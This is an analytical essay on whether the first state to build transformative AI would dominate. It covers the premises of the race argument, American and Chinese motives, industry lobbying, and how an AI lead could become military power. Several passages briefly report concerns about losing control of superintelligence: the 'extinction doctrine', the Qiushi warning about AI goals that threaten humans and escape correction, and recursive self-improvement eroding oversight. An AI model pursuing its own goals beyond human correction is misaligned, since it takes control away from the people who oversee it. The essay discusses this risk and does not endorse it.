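# Military motives for building transformative AI first, and whether the first builder decides the outcome

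## The argument for being first, step by step

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy, science and war at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Companies in the United States and China are working towards it, and many American officials, company leaders and analysts believe the United States has to build it before China does. They expect the technology to make its owners rich, but the reason they usually give for hurrying is political. They think whoever has it first will be able to decide which states keep their independence, which kinds of government survive and what rules apply to the technology itself. A state therefore pursues transformative AI to make these decisions itself, or at least to prevent anyone else from making them for it.

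Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes the argument for being first as a belief about who becomes the "primary arbiter of the future". The post, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, argues that the reasoning looks simple but depends on several premises. A person can accept some and reject others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

### The terms

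Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of "frogs or fieldmice". Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world. An AGI that never left the laboratory would not be transformative, but a collection of narrower systems might be.

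Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The choice of label doesn't matter much for the argument about racing, because any AI that would put its owner decisively ahead of everyone else can serve as the target.

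An intelligence explosion is a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and the research yields better AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI might drive this loop by writing better algorithms, designing better chips, or helping to make more of those chips. They think the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

A race is a contest in which the aim of building transformative AI first drives most of each side's choices about AI. This definition follows *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which draws two practical rules from it. A racing state avoids anything that would slow its own most advanced AI work, whether regulation or voluntary restraint, and it tries to slow its competitors' work. By this definition, a government can spend enormous sums on AI without racing, if it wants faster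 growth or better hospitals and would want them just as much without a rival.

Steering the outcome means deciding how the world is arranged once transformative AI exists, in a lasting way and even if others resist. This is much more than being rich or influential. It may be somewhat less than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination".

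### The four premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions. In the terms above, they come to this:

1. It is technically possible to build transformative AI soon.
2. The first state to control it gains a decisive advantage over the others.
3. It matters greatly which state holds that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to build it, or will.

Therefore one's own state should race.

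Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument in order to attack it, as does Mateusz, so it is worth checking the reconstruction against someone who believes it. The reconstruction seems fair, since all four premises appear in *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", wrote that if America and its allies lose "we risk it all", and proposed to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

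The premise about feasibility makes the argument urgent, because few people would reorganise a country's policy around a machine they expected in 2090. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that forecasts have moved earlier quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is named for the year by which the company expects transformative systems to have arrived.

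The premise about decisive advantage explains why a state would want to be first. The usual reasoning, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that AGI can automate most or all labour, that large groups of AGI systems working together can greatly speed up economic and technical progress, and that a state far ahead in wealth and technology can turn this lead into military superiority. The premise also defines what it means to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no GDP race, because nothing would count as winning it. Without a decisive advantage, a country might still want better AI than its neighbours, but coming second would be much less frightening, since the other countries could hold out against the winner, at least jointly, and eventually catch up.

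Not every advocate describes a contest with a finishing line. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies one, and describes an ongoing contest over the values, rules and norms of a world with AI in it, although in the same paper it hopes to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the winner's advantage as a quantity that runs from 0, where coming first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. The premise can therefore be stronger or weaker, and somebody who would put the figure at 0.3 is making a different argument from Aschenbrenner's, even if both recommend the same export controls.

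Mateusz cuts the argument up differently, into four theses about the United States:

- The theoretical thesis: it is possible to develop AI that would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- The beneficial hegemony thesis: other things equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with that advantage.
- The practical thesis: the United States can get such AI from where it now stands, soon enough to justify the investment.
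- The race optimality thesis: trying to get it is the country's best bet for making its values dominate, even if the attempt provokes its rivals or allies.

The two lists overlap but are not identical. Separating the theoretical thesis from the practical one allows for someone who thinks AI could in principle deliver world domination but doubts that Washington could have it within any useful period. The four numbered premises do not by themselves show that a state should race, because racing has drawbacks and other countries react to it. China might answer an American project with one of its own or, in the extreme case, with a pre-emptive strike. The race optimality thesis adds the missing premise, that racing is still better than the alternatives once these drawbacks and reactions are counted. Finishing ahead of the rival would not be enough to show this because, as Mateusz notes, an arms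 race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even while one gains on the other.

Some advocates say the effort is worthwhile even if it prompts China to race, but Mateusz finds that they more often say China would race anyway. That premise makes hurrying look necessary and removes the worry that it will provoke China. Roussel and colleagues describe a stronger version of this argument as the prevailing view. In that version, racing is the better choice for each state whatever the other does, even when both can see that it might end in catastrophe.

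Some of the advocates' supporting arguments are for building AGI soon, and would apply even if there were only one country. AGI that does what its makers intend could cure diseases and raise growth, so it would be better to have it sooner. Safety research may need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing down might do little for safety. The prospect of an intelligence explosion bears more directly on the race, because it makes AGI seem closer and a small lead seem more valuable. Aschenbrenner adds a safety reason for being well ahead. A state with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, while a state with a two-month lead would have no margin to do so.

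### Three claims inside the second premise

The claim that the first state to control transformative AI gains a decisive advantage depends on at least three assumptions.

One step in the argument is that a lead in AI becomes power over other states. Better software would not be enough by itself, so advocates suppose that it leads to new weapons, much greater industrial output or superhuman hacking, which would let the leader overcome its rivals. Aschenbrenner expects automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

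Another step in the argument is that the lead lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from supporters of what it calls the "dominance doctrine". Their reasoning relies on the intelligence explosion. Once AI does most AI research, the side with the better AI also improves faster, so the gap widens, and a state that crosses this threshold slightly ahead can end up out of reach. Aschenbrenner accordingly thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Amodei hopes democracies can turn even a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". Whether a lead lasts is separate from whether it gives a state power over others. A state might hold an overwhelming weapon for six weeks, too briefly to use it, or stay a year ahead for decades without being able to coerce anyone.

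The remaining claim is that the builder stays in control of what it has built. Amadori and colleagues regard this claim as the dividing line between the dominance doctrine and the "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become.

Two of these claims are easy to miss because careful authors tend to state them as conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "successfully controlling AGI, while competitors do not" confers a decisive advantage. Read literally, that is a claim about power alone. It leaves open whether the first builder will control its AGI and how long competitors will be without one. A state has to establish both separately before it can conclude that building AGI first would let it decide what happens.

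### Better for us, or better for the world

The third premise, that it matters who holds the advantage, needs a "to whom". Mateusz remarks that advocates often leave this open and, when pressed, say that they mean good for American, Western or democratic values, or even good for humans in general. These are different claims, and they support different arguments:

- The national-interest version: our state will be much safer and better off if it holds the advantage than if a rival does.
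- The moral version: the world will be much better off if our state holds the advantage than if a rival does.

The national-interest version can be true of both the United States and China. Each would be in danger if the other could dominate it, whatever the merits of either government, so each has a reason to race. The moral version can be true of at most one of them, by any one standard of what is good for the world. It is also harder to establish, because it depends on comparing how particular governments would behave with a power no government has had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that advocates could argue that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power, and would either leave other countries mostly alone or spread and entrench liberal democracy. They criticize the national-interest version because it is less demanding.

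The versions also have different practical implications. Someone moved only by the moral version has no objection to some other decent state winning, and has to count harm to foreigners as a reason against racing. If national interest is the only motive, there is reason to worry about any winner that could later turn unfriendly, however well it governs at home.

In practice, people give the security and moral reasons together, sometimes in the same sentence. Amodei wants democracies to set the terms for powerful AI so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them or abuse their own people. Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence "a matter of national security". Elsewhere in the same essay, he gives a rather unusual moral reason: nobody knows what the right values are, so the winner should be a society that lets different values compete and corrects its errors, whereas a dictator with superintelligence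 could impose one doctrine permanently.

### How the idea spread

Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), which considered how a state or another group might take over the world by reaching superintelligence first. For most of the following decade, people who spoke of an AI race meant something vaguer. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) observed that such language was spreading, sometimes in military settings but also well beyond them, while companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The Intercept (2019) published a complaint that people were making comparisons with the Cold War space race without defining victory over China: "Beat them at what, exactly?" In 2020 a House Armed Services Committee report recommended that the United States focus on winning the AI race,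 and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz judged it at best ambiguous whether any of this concerned world domination or just another economic competition.

The ambiguity ended in 2024, which Mateusz credits mostly to two essays. In June, Aschenbrenner insisted that "the free world must prevail". In October, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use the threat of its military superiority and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to win over other countries. Amodei did not use the word "race", but the physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, read "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI. He reported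 that the idea was gaining support among national-security, technology and AI safety people in the United States and allied countries. By the end of the year, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Anthropic restated the case more guardedly in May 2026, writing that the success of the transition "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first".

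## What states want from being first

A government could accept all four premises of the argument for racing and still be unclear about what it wants the advantage for. People who talk about an AI race usually have one of four motives in mind, and often several at once:

- The state wants to dominate. It would like to decide how other states live, whether or not they threaten it.
- The state wants to avoid domination by a rival that builds the technology first.
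- The state wants an ordinary military advantage, such as better targeting, cyber operations, drones and planning, much as it wants better aircraft.
- The state wants wealth or prestige: faster growth, more exports, and the standing that comes with a great scientific achievement.

To separate these motives, suppose a government had proof that no rival could ever build transformative AI. Only the fear of domination would disappear. A government that wanted to dominate others would still hurry, because it couldn't do so until the technology existed. So would one that wanted better targeting, since its adversaries would still have armies, and one that wanted growth, since each year of delay would mean a year of growth lost. These motives would be less urgent because nobody else could get there first, but they would still be reasons to build, and probably to build quickly.

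How American officials respond to news about China should depend on what they want from transformative AI. Whether China is racing to build it, or will, matters a great deal to an official who fears Chinese domination, but much less to one who wants cheaper medicine or better drones.

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued. By then the American government had other uses for the weapon, including ending the war with Japan.

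Outsiders can't easily tell whether a state wants to dominate or only fears being dominated. Becoming dominant is the surest protection against a dominant rival, so governments with either motive may well buy the same chips and build the same data centres. Officials' stated aims are weak evidence, since few would admit to wanting dominance. It helps to also look at what governments do, especially at choices that would make sense under only one of these motives.

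### What American governments have wanted

The clearest official call for a race came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). This is a race in the strict sense, because the stated aim is to get there first. The recommendation fits the first two motives better than the others, since selling software doesn't require a program like the Manhattan Project, but it is unclear which of the two the commissioners had in mind.

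The Biden administration's policy seems to have been driven more by fear of domination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and slowing China down became central to its strategy. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that its every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Export controls cost American companies sales, a loss that a government would accept more readily if it feared what China might build than if it mainly wanted wealth.

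Under President Trump the language became more aggressive, but the policy moved towards commerce. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, begins by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Taken literally, this is the first motive. But most of the plan is about removing regulation, building infrastructure faster, buying more AI for the government and getting other countries to adopt American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory in commercial terms, as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and an official who holds that view has little reason to race towards AGI.

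The administration has also repeatedly loosened export controls on chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Selling China the chips would be a strange risk for anyone who thought a small Chinese lead could end American independence, although Sacks's argument can be read as defensive, since dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage over Chinese AI.

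Trump's statements are compatible with almost any motive. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he said in September 2026, adding that the country was leading China and would continue to. In October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and, the Washington Examiner reported, put the director of national intelligence in charge of it. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he was thinking more about security than exports, but a name and an appointment are thin evidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026), a blog post, reports that in November, after meeting Xi Jinping, the president announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". That worry is about the technology itself, whoever owns it, and doesn't fit any of the four motives.

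Officials and former officials have been a little more forthcoming in interviews. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with eighteen people, most of them senior figures from American defence, intelligence or the nuclear weapons laboratories. Pat Fitch, deputy director of Los Alamos, thought that "the most important thing is to get there first". Fitch's examples were fusion power on the grid and a $500 electric car, and the prize was to "own the economy of the world". The motive here is wealth rather than weapons, although the remark can also be read as a warning about a rival getting there first.

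Others in the group talked about ordinary military advantage. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, worried that enemies could use AI to find American forces from patterns in how they operate. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought AI's military effect would depend less on the technology than on whether the armed forces could absorb it. He compared them to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". If Danzig is right, an army that is slow to change its habits would gain little from having the best AI a year early. A state that wants better targeting and planning would then have much more reason to be first to use AI well than to be first to build it.

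The Pentagon's budget fits this more modest motive. Transformer reports that the department's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Pruet and colleagues put its total spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025, so the 2024 AI request was little more than one per cent of that. Some military AI spending will fall under other headings, but these sums are clearly too small for a crash programme to build AGI, which private companies are funding instead.

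The interviewees often raised the danger of authoritarian governments using AI without democratic accountability, which is closer to the second motive. None of the printed remarks expressed a wish to rule other countries, but this is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose whom to interview and which remarks to print, and people are careful about what they say for publication. The answers do show how unsettled the question was among people whose job is to have a view on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers as torn between the claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

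This evidence suggests that the United States has several motives. Fear of China explains the chip controls, and commercial interests explain their relaxation. The armed forces want better tools and would want them even without those two motives.

### Who told Washington that China was racing

*The most dangerous fiction* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting geopolitical dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the language of an AI race, concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

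The most detailed evidence about those actors comes from an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman tried to persuade American intelligence officials to put billions into OpenAI by telling them that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with a $249 million defence contract, marked Trump's inauguration in 2025 with a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

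AI companies and investors have used the same warning to support very different requests. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website on which opponents of SB 1047 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Californian bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and brought it into every proposal, including one to roll back copyright restrictions on training data. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

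Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from a confrontational policy exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison seems apt, but it can't show that the threat is imaginary, because an interested party can still be right. Transformer itself grants that some of the story's promoters are true believers with legitimate concerns.

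There are commercial interests on both sides. Nvidia, which earns money by selling chips to China, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anyone who dismisses Scale AI's warnings because of its defence contracts should dismiss Nvidia's reassurances on the same grounds, so commercial motives don't settle the question.

Many people in Washington believe in the race, and agreement among so many well-informed people is normally good evidence. The lobbying affects how much weight to give it, because their agreement is weaker evidence if they heard the claim from the same few companies or from each other. Altman's 2017 pitch suggests that at least some of those companies made the claim before they had much to support it. Looking at China is a better way to test it.

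### What Chinese officials and laboratories want

In China, the easiest motive to document is ordinary military advantage. The People's Liberation Army calls its effort to bring AI into weapons, command and logistics "intelligentization". In May 2026 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control opened the eleventh in a series of military technology expos in Beijing. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese news, reports that exhibitors there showed unmanned systems and an AI system for maintenance. Armies everywhere want such technology, and they can want it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

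China's main motive in civilian policy appears to be economic growth. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry to address the urgent problems of the economy and an ageing population. China's top planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places this attitude in a long tradition of treating science as a main driver of development and state-building.

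States also want the prestige of being first. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times in August 2026, boasts that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open-source model, and calls it a member of the "China team". A company, not the state, released the model for anyone to download, but the state applauded. A government that saw its best AI as a future means of domination would probably not be pleased to see it given away. A speaker on ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi* offers the simpler explanation that Beijing regards AI as a normal technology, and therefore as a good export.

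The think tank CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of developments in China to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. CNAS concludes that none is enough by itself and that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and it might never be.

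Some of the companies have gone further than the government. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, develops the GLM models. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research before short-term revenue. *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (TechNode, 2026) lists the plan's four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". Models that train themselves entirely would be a step towards an intelligence explosion. By November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them, a critical path to AGI. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

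In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and saw an "implementable and actionable path" to it. Luo was speaking at the Zhongguancun Forum, China's leading state-backed technology event. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) notes that major policymakers were in the room. Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

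These people give scientific and commercial reasons for pursuing the research method they describe. In the remarks reported so far, none of them says that the first country to succeed will rule the others. jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. If so, they could be working on what Americans fear without expecting the superintelligence that makes it frightening. Someone who expects AI to become about as capable as a good scientist may see self-improvement as a way to spend less on salaries.

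In mid-November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came closer to the American way of thinking when it published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", some may regard the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. But it is now hard to maintain that nobody near the top of the Chinese system has thought about an intelligence explosion. The article's concern is loss of control, in which no human institution can correct or stop the most powerful AI systems, and not dominating America or being dominated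 by it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that China is pursuing AGI and that the Party treats frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as inseparable. In this view, breakthroughs secure China's own control over general intelligence, widespread use brings money and political legitimacy, and each helps the other. On this reading, Xi Jinping was already treating breakthroughs as a means to national power at a Politburo session in 2018, local governments have promoted AGI since 2020, and the AI+ plan added AGI-linked targets to China's benchmarks for modernization. The Wire China also calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment means it is "not AGI-pilled".

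Promoting widespread use of AI doesn't imply that China has given up on AGI, since American companies also want their AI in every office while they pursue AGI. The textual evidence is harder to judge because the two sides describe the same document differently. Transformer finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ plan, while Jamestown sees targets linked to AGI. These accounts can both be true if the link is Jamestown's interpretation. Translation may add to the confusion, since the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide application more than a superhuman mind. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does use the term and promises to "explore development paths" towards AGI, which suggests that the government wants to monitor the technology.

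Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent ones, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that real AGI needs a body and has to learn from the physical world. American Affairs finds that this view has reached high-level national documents, including the Five-Year Plan, though it says the comparison of AI with electricity may be more influential. A country where leading scientists think larger language models are the wrong way to reach AGI is less likely to stake everything on a race to build them.

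At a Washington event described in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that Xi Jinping ought to find the American laboratories' lead "nearly intolerable" if he believed what they were saying, and asked why AI had not done more to destabilize US-China relations. The obvious answer in 2025 was that Beijing did not believe the laboratories. Or it may have half believed them and thought it could catch up, or seen nothing useful to do about it. But a government that feared domination within a few years would probably show some sign of alarm.

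Funding is weaker evidence than it once seemed that China is not racing. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including in its public offering, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. The gap remains, but Zhipu has since raised much more. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) reports that Zhipu sold HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion) of new shares in July 2026, twice what it had raised before, and intends to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. China's state chip fund has also been negotiating to lead a funding round for the AI company DeepSeek, which ETO puts at $45 billion. It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese company that builds large language models. This shows growing state interest, although a government that had been racing since 2018 would presumably have made such an investment sooner.

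Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion therefore holds up in part. Leading Chinese developers now say that AI might soon improve itself, and a Party journal has discussed where this could lead, so the belief is no longer only one that Americans attribute to China. But the second half of the story he describes, that China wants superintelligence to secure lasting dominance, still comes mostly from Americans. Neither China's official plans nor the laboratory leaders' remarks give that as the goal.

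A side is racing, in the sense used here, only if the aim of building transformative AI first drives most of its choices. Some Chinese companies may be racing in this sense, at least against each other, but the Chinese state doesn't appear to be. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, a step it describes as necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. A secret project could still exist, but it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that went without them would probably notice.

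The argument for racing assumes that a rival is racing or will race, and the evidence that a rival won't start is much weaker than the evidence that it isn't racing now. The speaker on ChinaTalk who thinks Beijing sees AI as a normal technology also thinks this view might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and doesn't doubt that the government could change course if something frightened it. Chinese laboratories are already working on the parts of the problem that would matter most. If the government decided to race, the early signs would probably be an order to pool computing power, an end to free downloads of the best models, and silence from people like Tang Jie.

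## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

The first state to build transformative AI would own remarkable software and many data centres, but its rivals would still have their armies, factories and, in several cases, nuclear weapons. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The owner would have to find particular tasks that yield wealth, power or influence and that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks could sometimes prove unworkable.

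CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: faster growth and production, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. A state can also lose power through these mechanisms. For example, a state that lost control of its AI could end up weaker than a rival that had built none. People who expect the first builder to dominate other states are mostly thinking of military capabilities and growth.

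### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the whole world. A state might have this ability and never use it. The definition also counts advantages other than technology, so a lead in AI could be decisive for a country with a large army and many allies but not for a country without them.

Other writers use the term differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds a condition about time, requiring that the state be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets a narrower test of whether a state could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is easier to assess, but a state that passed the test would not necessarily rule the countries it disarmed. After destroying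 all of China's missiles, for example, it would still have to deal with 1.4 billion people who had not agreed to obey it.

Mateusz separates several degrees of advantage:

- Better bargaining terms. Rivals concede more in negotiations, but the leader still has to compromise.
- Victory in a costly war. The leader would eventually win, perhaps even against all its rivals together, but with heavy losses.
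- The power to impose terms at acceptable cost. The leader can make other countries live by its values, and keep them doing so, without doing anything it would find morally intolerable.

Mateusz thinks that advocates of racing are usually thinking of the power to impose terms on other states. How much technology this takes depends on what the leading state finds intolerable. A government willing to kill millions of people might be able to impose its terms with weapons that would be of little use to a government unwilling to do so.

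The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it couldn't establish the lasting political orders it wanted with the commitment it was willing to make. Mateusz counts all three wars as abject failures, which is a little too simple, since American forces drove the Taliban from Kabul and Saddam Hussein from Baghdad within weeks of attacking. A state that only wants to stop a rival from threatening it therefore needs a smaller advantage than one that wants to remake the rival.

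Mateusz's most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people live with Stone Age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. Industrial countries haven't imposed their way of life on the islanders despite an enormous technological gap. But this is weak evidence about power, because India, which governs the island, has little to gain there and forbids visits. India could quickly occupy the island if it were willing to kill the inhabitants. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* repeats the opposite comparison, in which the sole owner of superintelligence would be as overwhelming as "the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The Spaniards did quickly impose their rule, although smallpox and many thousands of local allies helped them.

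Unlike these weaker societies, China, Russia and the United States can all destroy an opponent's cities, so an advantage over any of these three states would have to be of a different kind.

### Faster weapons research

The most general route to military power is to invent better weapons sooner. *Situational Awareness* predicts a century of military progress within a decade, which would require research to go at least ten times as fast as it does now.

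As an illustration, suppose that AI speeds up weapons research exactly tenfold. A nine-month lead is then worth 7.5 years of progress at the old pace, and a 20-year gap needs a two-year lead. (A rival without the AI would also make a little progress in the meantime. Allowing for this, nine months gives a gap of 6.75 years, and a 20-year gap takes a little over 2.2 years.)

These are gaps in weapon designs, which a state can't fight with until it has built the weapons, delivered them to its forces and trained people to use them. The table subtracts the time this takes from the lead. It shows how many years' worth of progress at the old pace the leader would have in the field on the day its rival got equally good AI.

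| Lead in AI | No time to build | Six months to build | One year to build | Three years to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two years | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Three years | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The lead may still have value despite the zeros. If the rival needs just as long to build its own weapons, the leader will have better forces for a while after the rival has caught up in AI. But slow building delays this advantage and gives the rival a warning and time to take whatever measures it can carry out quickly.

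Building can be very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take about a decade. Generous and colleagues worry about this mainly for the defender, because an enemy with good AI might find ways around the American deterrent faster than the United States could modify it. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some the United States developed but never deployed, though they admit that this could set off an arms race.

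The tenfold figure is also an assumption. There are some cases of much faster progress. Between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure improved so slowly that matching the AI system AlphaFold would have taken until the 2070s at the same rate. Generous and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer is cheap, as in code-breaking or the design of shaped charges, because it can then try many ideas. Generating and testing a thousand new code-breaking algorithms costs a few hundred dollars. But many weapons need slow and expensive tests. If tests that AI can't shorten take up a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast.

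Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks, in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks a lead in superintelligence of "a year or two or three" could be equally decisive. If superintelligence sped up technological progress tenfold, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30, not counting the time needed to build the weapons, but a one-year lead would be worth only 10. He also suggests that "mere months" might be enough, which would require either a much greater speed-up (fortyfold, for six months to be worth 20 years) or a weapon that is ready almost immediately.

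The 1991 Gulf War is a poor example of domination, because the coalition stopped once it had liberated Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The coalition also had months to assemble its forces nearby, bombed for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground, and faced an enemy without nuclear weapons. The war shows that a side with better technology can win a limited victory with very few losses, at least against an enemy that lets it prepare.

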